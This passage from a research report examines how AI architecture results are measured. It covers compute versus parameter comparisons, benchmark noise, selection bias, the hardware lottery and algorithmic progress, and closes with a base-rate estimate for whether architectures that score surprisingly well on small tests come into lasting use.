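Two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, especially if one reuses its parameters. In Tay and colleagues' tests, the base-size Universal Transformer had 43% fewer parameters than the standard transformer but did 78% more arithmetic. It also scored lower on SuperGLUE, 67.9 against 74.0. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that models can rank differently on parameter count, arithmetic and speed, so a paper that reports only one of these can mislead.

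Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what repetition is worth. They trained 116 language models that ran a block of layers one, two, four or eight times, and kept the total number of layer computations the same. Their results fit this formula, where r is the number of repetitions:

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the repeated block

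An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block helps as much as adding new layers, and 0 would mean that repetition doesn't help at all. Running a block four times takes four times as much compute as running it once, but helps only as much as giving the block about 1.9 times as many parameters. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. It would be true that the looped model "matches a model 40% larger", but an ordinary model trained with the same compute would perform better.

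*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) proposes correcting comparisons by multiplying a looped model's parameter count by its number of loops. Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter version, with four loops, should then be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops, should be compared with one of 112 billion.

*SMELT* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, matching parameters, arithmetic per token and the memory needed for long texts. In one example, the looped model runs the middle six of its 12 layers twice. The team made the model narrower to offset the extra arithmetic, then added experts to restore the lost parameters. All three quantities ended up within 4% of the baseline's.

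A baseline can be weak even when it uses as much computation as the new model. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on a grammar test, while a 48-layer standard model that took the same computation to run scored 70.8%. The comparison used three seeds and tuned learning rates. But training data was limited, and standard models got worse as they got deeper. The shallowest did best, at 75.2%, only about one point below the looped model.

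Extra computation may not explain the whole advantage of looped models on reasoning tests. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal training compute, in which looped models were worse than ordinary models at predicting text and recalling facts but matched or beat them on reasoning.

### Noise in small test sets

A benchmark contains only a sample of the problems it could have contained. If a model would solve a fraction p of all such problems, its score on N of them has this standard error:

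standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For a model that solves 40% of tasks, the standard error is 2.4 points on 400 tasks and 4.9 points on 100. If two such models are tested on different problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. A lead must be about twice that to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which is about 6.8 points on 400 tasks or 13.6 on 100.

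Testing both models on the same problems lowers the required lead, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single score. The required lead is then 4.8 points on 400 tasks and 9.6 on 100. By this rule of thumb, HRM's 3.3-point lead over an ordinary transformer in ARC Prize's ablation could be chance.

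Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second kind. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a typical comparison that ignores which questions each model solved needs an 11-point lead to be distinguishable from noise. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required lead to between 2 and 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends that developers publish the differences between models with their standard errors.

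In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The tests included two sets of American competition problems, AIME'24 (30 problems, each worth 3.3 points) and AMC'23 (40 problems, each worth 2.5 points). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. (The paper calls the 15 points a standard deviation, but it is probably a range, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed about 9 points.) The same model's AIME'24 score also differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

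Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, which reduces the answer noise but not the question noise. DeepSeek's R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula above gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run, so the question noise must be about √(8.3² − 4.8²), or 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the answer noise from 4.8 points to 1.5 but leaves the question noise at 6.7.

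For small puzzle networks, variation between training runs matters more. Measuring it takes more compute, because each new seed requires training the network again. Even Zhao and colleagues based their noise floor on only three runs.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a design, each of which would solve 40% of all possible tasks, and publishes the one with the highest score. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score, on average, 1.87 standard errors above its true ability. That is 4.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 400 tasks and 9.1 on one of 100. The team will appear to have found an improvement even though all its variants are equally good.

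In practice, the variants share a test set, so their errors are correlated. An unusually easy set of puzzles raises every score and doesn't help one variant beat another. If every pair of variants has the same correlation, the formula becomes:

expected exaggeration = 1.87 × standard error × √(1 − correlation)

A correlation of 0.75 would halve the exaggeration, to 2.3 points on 400 tasks and 4.6 on 100.

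Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on real leaderboards by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, and the estimated exaggeration was 0.9 points. Thirteen systems were too close together to separate reliably. If all 13 had been equally good and their errors independent, the exaggeration would have been about 3 points.

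Even a 0.9-point exaggeration matters on a leaderboard where records rise slowly. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, estimates of the exaggeration ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. Halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks.

The same thing happens within a single project. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the software picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions. When the researchers tested the chosen versions on other questions, the gains shrank by about as much as a simple model of noise predicted.

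To correct for this, researchers can choose a variant on one set of tasks and test it on another. Keeping the test secret isn't enough if the organisers use it to rank many entries, because the top entry will still rank first partly by luck. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks, the winners' scores on that half were on average 2.4 points too high compared with their scores on the other half. Papers should also report how many variants the team tried, because readers usually can't find out otherwise.

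### Fitting to one benchmark

Even a score free of noise can be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. Developers may choose training data, settings or parts of a design because they help on one benchmark. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudoku, for example, solved no mazes. Some benchmarks also contain a shortcut, as RAVEN did.

Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for this problem by retesting published models under the same conditions on six mathematics benchmarks. The models had received extra training for reasoning, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. AIME'25 is the following year's version of the AIME'24 exam. These are some of the average scores over ten runs, in per cent:

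| Starting model | Extra training | AIME'24, before → after | AIME'25, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | Open-RS2, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | LIMR, reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
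| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | OpenThinker, supervised fine-tuning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

LIMR gained 10 points on the older exam and nothing on the newer one, while DeepScaleR and OpenThinker gained about the same on both. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that many reinforcement-learning methods overfit to familiar exams. LIMR's result alone would be weak evidence for this, because each exam has only 30 problems and the 2025 exam was harder, but the same pattern in several models makes the conclusion more convincing.

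This retest compared training methods, so it can't show how often new architectures fail. But its lessons about measurement also apply to architectures: small exams are unreliable, software and hardware can affect scores, and new questions are a better test than familiar ones.

The choice of tasks can decide which architecture wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took about 55 models from Narang and colleagues' retest and ranked them on different sets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different rankings of the top three.

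They found the same problem in the Long Range Arena, the benchmark where S4 later became known. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they list. Leaving out the path-tracing task would have put a different model at the top.

Repeated use can also make a test less reliable, since each new model builds on what scored well before. This is a clear danger in theory, but Dehghani and colleagues cite a study of classification contests on the website Kaggle that found no significant overfitting of this kind. A new test set is still the best check. For a puzzle network that learns each benchmark separately, a good test would be to retrain it on a new kind of puzzle without changing its design or settings.

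### How tests miss good designs

Noise hides real improvements as well as creating false ones. Suppose a new design would solve 42% of all possible tasks and a baseline would solve 40%. By Wang's rule of thumb, a test with 400 tasks has only about a 13% chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,700 tasks, far more than ARC-AGI-1 has. Failing to find a small gain on such a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the gain doesn't exist.

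Benchmarks can favour established designs too. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits the transformer's attention. A new design must also compete with a standard one that many teams have already refined.

Large tests are expensive, so some ideas never get one. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their full comparison on a second type of processor because it would have cost about as much as the original. Schwethelm and colleagues trained only two models at about 20 times the compute of their largest regular runs, and the looped model's disadvantage was about the same as at smaller scale. But a design that helps only in large models would show no benefit in small experiments.

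Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes another way good ideas are missed. An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Graphics processors, developed for games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

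The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited AI based on logical rules, and Hooker argues that this helped that approach stay popular into the 1980s.

A newer example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the accelerators that most AI researchers use. New chips could solve this, but Hooker estimates that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer to support designs that already have many users.

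This can reinforce itself. According to figures from Google's chip designers in *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026), transformers made up 76% of the models on the company's own AI chips in 2026, and their share had risen steadily. That could be because the chips suit transformers, because transformers are better, or both.

### How much hardware can explain

People could blame the hardware lottery for the failure of almost any design. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also points out that the transformer's good fit with graphics processors doesn't prove that its rivals were better.

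The excuse is more believable when a design does well for the amount of arithmetic it uses and loses only on speed. Mixture of softmaxes partly fits, since it passed its 2021 retest but trained slowly. However, some of its slowness came from extra arithmetic, which better hardware wouldn't remove. The Universal Transformer fits poorly, since it scored lower despite doing more arithmetic.

Hardware also explains little about why most of the other designs faded. The Relation Network and the SCAN architecture CGPS lost to their rivals on accuracy, not speed. Hardware is a better explanation for the Differentiable Neural Computer, which was slow to train, but faster chips would not have made its results more consistent.

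Hardware affects when an idea succeeds more than whether it does. The LSTM and deep image networks succeeded only after more computing power became available. Software can shorten this delay, as it did for Mamba.

A design that is poorly suited to current hardware is less likely to achieve lasting adoption, even if it would be better on other chips. If it has to wait for a new chip, it will probably count as faded after five years, even if it succeeds later.

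## How much of AI's progress has come from new architectures?

One architectural change, the move from LSTMs to transformers, may account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Since transformers became standard, better data and new training methods seem to have contributed more than new architectures, although the leading companies publish too little for outsiders to be sure.

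### Measuring progress in compute

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance

If an old design needs 8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. A developer who switches to the new design and keeps the same compute budget gets a model that the old design would have needed four times as much compute to match. The measure puts architectures, optimizers and data on one scale, but it covers only training. A design such as Mamba, which needs less compute to generate long answers, could have a gain of 1 and still be worth adopting.

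Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually count everything except compute, including better training data. The essay suggests that data probably matters a great deal. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their architectures look too similar to explain such a difference.

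### One large change and many small ones

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older parts one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

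Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU gave a 1.17x gain over the activation function it replaced, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44x. The largest gains, about 1.9x each, came from the AdamW optimizer and from rescaling the network's numbers before each layer's main computation rather than after. Changing the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05x. The papers that first proposed such changes generally reported larger gains than later comparisons found.

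The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes gives a predicted combined gain of a factor of 3.43, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 on another reading of their data. They compare reversing a change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Ablations of this kind can give each component too much credit because they remove it from a system built around it.

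Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the team could explain a total gain of only about 76 at this small scale. To look for the rest, it trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−s)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent s, which shows how quickly extra compute reduces the remaining loss, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Epoch AI estimates from the team's curves that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

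Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget that the team uses for 2023, the curves give this division. Because the gains multiply, the shares are of the logarithm of the total:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
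| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not a change in architecture. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should have increased training data about as fast as model size.

The 72% is much less certain than it looks. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain, which the paper's abstract gives as 6,930, could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, and Melis and colleagues' retest showed how much tuning can help an LSTM. Under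 every alternative the team tried, the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and data together made up most of the gain, but the transformer's own share remains uncertain.

An advantage that grows with scale can make an old invention look like continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Some of the steady yearly progress in such statistics therefore comes from developers putting more compute into the transformer, a design from 2017.

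### Progress since the transformer

The best public comparison for the years when transformers were already standard is an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a typical open model recipe and a typical public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing the data from 2019's to 2025's gave a gain of 12.0. Changing the model recipe from GPT-2's to that of Ai2's OLMo 2 gave a gain of 3.7, which includes the effects of optimizers and training settings, so architecture alone must have contributed less.

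Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Small models have little capacity, so they may benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text. Many model changes also made it possible to use more compute by preventing training from breaking down or memory from running out. A compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model doesn't include this benefit, just as Zhao and colleagues' retest missed QK-Norm's main benefit.

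Estimates for the leading models are higher but don't separate architecture from the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models and used this formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, only the compute changes, which gives an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs so much between the families. Llama 3.1 alone would give a yearly gain of 20.

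Estimates from other methods vary just as widely. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2× and 50×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.2×, based on the falling price of running open models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16× to 60× by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. This range describes how fast followers catch up to a level, which is easier than reaching it first.

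On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for the final training run.

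His figures show that models can improve greatly with almost no change in pretraining loss. The capability index here is Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI publishes:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

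The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A better architecture would normally lower the pretraining loss, so the jump from GPT-4o to o1 probably came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored below both reasoning models.

It is less clear how much new architectures contributed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. New architectures could be part of the reason, but so could data, optimizers or larger training runs, and the published curves don't show how much each contributed.

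### Two reasoning gains without a new architecture

Chain-of-thought prompting produced a surprising improvement in reasoning without changing the model. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google put eight examples with intermediate reasoning steps into the prompt of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. PaLM's score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The technique did little for models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters, so a team that tested it only on small models would have rejected it.

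OpenAI turned the same idea into a training method with o1, previewed in September 2024, using reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought. Epoch AI estimated that this improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It fitted a curve to the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate that a model without reasoning training would need about 9 times GPT-4o's compute to match o1. Two mathematics tests gave gains of the same order. For Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, again centred on about 10.

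The figure is unreliable for three reasons. First, reasoning models write far more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off, and Epoch AI attributes about half of its gain (on a logarithmic scale) to this extra computation and the other half to training. Second, the method depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. Third, the tests had answers that software can check, and reasoning training helps most on such tests. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

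The trend over time is consistent with a large effect from reasoning training. Epoch AI's capability index for the leading models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist writes that progress in Anthropic's models also accelerated, in late 2025, and suggests that the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later. But Ho and colleagues' method dated the first acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so that date may not mean much.

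Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training can't show whether new methods last more often than new architectures, because these two cases are well known for having succeeded. A fair list would also include methods that disappointed, and the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues suggest there are many. Of the two, only chain-of-thought prompting is old enough to count as having lasted, since reasoning training can't qualify before September 2027.

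Methods may still do better than new architectures, because good methods should reach large models sooner. A developer can try a new prompt on a finished model within minutes and can add reasoning training to an existing one, whereas a new architecture usually means training a model from scratch. HRM's two modules may be the hard part of its design to transfer, while its practice of correcting drafts during training resembles methods that developers already use.

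### What a rare success is worth

Most of the gains from architecture seem to come from very few changes. By Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate, one architectural change contributed more than all the others combined, and the retests of individual components also found mostly small effects. Gains from data look more gradual, since they come from many rounds of collecting and filtering.

When gains are this uneven, the success rate is a poor measure of how much new designs contribute to progress. Suppose that of 50 new designs, 39 bring no gain, ten bring a 1.1-fold gain each and one brings a 100-fold gain. The ten modest gains multiply to only 2.6. A forecaster who dismissed all 50 designs would be roughly right about 49 of them but would miss the one responsible for nearly all the progress.

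The transformer's 352-fold gain, however, shouldn't be credited to surprising puzzle solvers in general, because it rests on a single case and the transformer became known for translation. The LSTM, the clearest success to begin with small artificial tests, appears in the calculation only as the baseline. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves are right, the transformer's advantage was also less than tenfold in small experiments and grew to hundreds of times only as developers increased their compute.

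Small tests can therefore miss a major design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts layers bring a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. How the gain changes with compute is more informative than its size in any one experiment. Researchers can begin to measure that change with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors. If a design's lead grows across such runs, that is a reason to test it at larger scale, but the lead could still reverse there, as Tay and colleagues found for several alternatives to the transformer.

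## What base rate do the cases support?

Eight designs that did surprisingly well on small tests of reasoning or memory are now at least five years old. One has lasted, two have partly lasted and five have faded. A standard formula gives the next such design a 20% chance of lasting. The true chance is probably nearer 10%, because these eight are the ones people remember, and many forgotten designs also failed.

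### The count

| Design | Year | Benchmark | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | Artificial long-delay tasks | Lasted | Standard in speech and translation by the mid-2010s |
| Neural Turing Machine and DNC | 2014, 2016 | Copying, bAbI | Faded | Slow, erratic training; learned writing never caught on |
| Memory Networks | 2015 | bAbI | Partly lasted | Soft lookup survives in attention |
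| Relation Network | 2017 | CLEVR | Faded | FiLM did better without comparing pairs |
| Wild Relation Network | 2018 | Matrix puzzles | Faded | Near chance on a second puzzle collection |
| Universal Transformer | 2018 | bAbI | Faded | Lost its lead in retests; saves no computation |
| SCAN architectures | 2019 | SCAN | Faded | Failed on a second test of the same ability |
| S4 | 2021 | Path-X | Partly lasted | Descendants work alongside attention in several top open models |

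The Neural Turing Machine and the DNC share a row because the second is the direct successor of the first, and the SCAN row covers several designs. S4 only just qualifies because it appeared at the end of October 2021.

Recent reports from developers support the verdict on S4. *Think Twice* (2026) describes the Metis-1.6 models, state-space hybrids in which only three of 20 layers, or two of 12, use attention. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet attractive for long texts but slower on short ones. It attributes the slowness to immature software, and the developers plan to return to the design.

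The Universal Transformer's verdict will change to "partly lasted" if OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proves to be a looped transformer, as rumoured. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Universal Transformer among the early examples of such models. Envisioning's glossary entry *Looped Transformer* (2026) attributes the rumour about Astra to The Information. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses, from a tweet by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, that the model has three or four loops. Raschka thinks the excitement is overdone, since looping only means reusing layers, and notes that a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, already runs its 22 layers twice.

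The count excludes eight designs that are too new to judge: CompressARC, HRM, TRM and URM from 2025, and HRM-Text, BDH-CQ, STRM and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model from 2026. None can count as faded before 2030. Six of the eight belong to HRM's family, so they may well succeed or fail together.

New evidence on looping in language models is mixed. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. An ordinary 28-layer model scored 12.8%. Running all 28 layers four times raised the score to 20.8%, and looping only the middle 12 layers raised it to 32.8%. But an ordinary model with 112 separate layers scored 47.6%, with the same depth of computation as four passes through 28 layers and four times the parameters. The team also tried separate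 fast and slow states, the idea behind HRM, and found no reliable gain.

The surveyed results also depend on the measure. Le and colleagues describe a 12-layer model run twice that beat an ordinary 24-layer model on mathematics problems (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting text. A looped model with only four distinct layers, run six times, was 4.5 points worse on the mathematics too.

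### From one in eight to 20%

One success in eight is 12.5%, but a raw share is a poor forecast when there are so few cases. Without the LSTM the share would be zero, and nobody should conclude from seven cases that such a design can never last. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, avoids this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

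estimated chance of success = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n the number of cases. One success in eight gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

The formula follows from a uniform prior, which is the assumption that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before anyone looks at the cases. The record then makes some rates more plausible than others. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly one success in eight is

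8 × p × (1 − p)^7

If each result has a probability p of becoming a lasting advance, the chance that exactly one of eight does is 38% when p is 10%, 34% when p is 20%, and 3% when p is 50%. Weighting every possible p by this chance gives an average p of 20% and a 95% probability that p is between about 3% and 48%.

A uniform prior is an optimistic assumption for new designs, because it makes a success rate of 90% as plausible as one of 10% even though standard architectures are hard to displace. A more sceptical forecaster might start with one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures. Adding these to the one success in eight real cases gives (1 + 1) ÷ (8 + 10), or 11%. With only eight real cases, the starting assumption affects the estimate about as much as the data do.

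### Other ways to count

Some verdicts are debatable, and so is the definition of success. These are the results of the same formula under different choices:

| What counts as a success | Change to the cases | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted | None | 1 of 8 | 20% | 3–48% |
| Lasted | Leave out the LSTM as a test of memory | 0 of 7 | 11% | 0–37% |
| Lasted | S4 goes on to last | 2 of 8 | 30% | 7–60% |
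| Lasted or partly lasted | None | 3 of 8 | 40% | 14–70% |
| Lasted or partly lasted | Memory Networks faded | 2 of 8 | 30% | 7–60% |
| Lasted or partly lasted | Universal Transformer partly lasted | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |
| Lasted or partly lasted | Add FiLM, which partly lasted | 4 of 9 | 45% | 19–74% |

With eight cases, changing any one verdict between success and failure moves the estimate by 10 points. Counting partial successes moves it by 20, so a forecaster should decide what "success" means before arguing about individual designs.

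### What the number hides

The intervals in the table account only for chance variation. They are calculated as if the eight cases were a fair sample of small designs with surprising scores, but the sample is not fair.

The most serious problem is that the count leaves out designs people have forgotten. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022), a survey of neural networks for matrix puzzles, lists 15 specialised designs besides the baselines, and only one of them, the Wild Relation Network, is in the count. None of the other 14 seems to have become standard in leading systems. If all 14 count as faded, the record becomes one success in 22, and the estimate falls from 20% to 8%, with an interval of 1% to 22%.

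That correction is probably too large for this one benchmark, since some of the 14 may have made only modest, unsurprising improvements. But the count also leaves out many designs tested on bAbI, CLEVR and SCAN.

Selective memory can also make the rate look too low. Several of the faded designs are famous partly because they disappointed people, and the count could be missing successes that developers adopted quietly. Successes are easier to trace than failures, though, because the developers of open models describe what they use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight were architectural, including the transformer, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, and none first became known for a small model's surprising score on a reasoning test. The catalogue covers only two models, but it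 suggests that the count is missing many more failures than successes. On balance, selective memory therefore makes the 20% too high.

Another problem is that some of the eight designs are related. The Wild Relation Network contains a Relation Network, so the failure of one made the failure of the other more likely. Memory Networks and the DNC both look up memories by content. Related cases carry less information than independent ones, so the true interval is wider, but the rate isn't shifted in a predictable direction. Counting each pair as a single case leaves one success in six, which gives an estimate of 25%, with an interval of 4% to 58%. At least five of the 14 matrix-puzzle designs also build on the Relation Network or the Wild Relation Network, so the same caution applies to them.

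The LSTM is 29 years old and S4 only five, so some designs that now count as faded may still succeed. The count therefore underestimates the chance that a design will *ever* succeed. It overestimates the chance of success within five years, because none of the eight had succeeded by that age. Zero successes in eight gives a five-year estimate of 10%, with an interval of 0% to 34%.

A reasonable working estimate is that a small, surprising design has a 10% chance of lasting and a 25% chance of at least partly lasting. The original estimates were 20% and 40%, and adding the forgotten matrix-puzzle designs lowers them to 8% and 17%. The working estimates are judgements that fall between these figures, and a forecaster could defend anything from about 2% to 30% for lasting success.

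### Has anyone followed a fair sample?

For a better estimate, researchers would need to select designs without regard to how each one turned out. They could take every paper from a given year that reported a surprising score for a new architecture, then check which designs were in use five and ten years later. No such study of neural network architectures appears to exist.

Several studies can show where lasting designs come from, but not what share of promising designs last, because they leave out designs that nobody adopted. Barnett began with innovations that had succeeded and traced them back to their original papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) picked known innovations from a survey of language models and checked which of the ten largest models used them.

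Zhao and colleagues did include failures, but their one success in 19 measures survival in a retest, not lasting use.

Other research suggests that a proper follow-up would be feasible. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) took 72,070 proposals for future work from 23,113 papers on language processing and used later papers to estimate which ones researchers had pursued. Many received attention within a few years, others later or not at all. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) traced the reuse of neural network components across 55,997 code repositories. A study combining the two approaches could start with papers and look for their designs in later code, although public code wouldn't show what companies use in private.

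*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracks how many scientific papers adopt each language model each year. Its lifespan estimates exclude models whose use is still rising. By the same logic, the base rate excludes HRM and its successors because they are still new.

### A comparison from medicine

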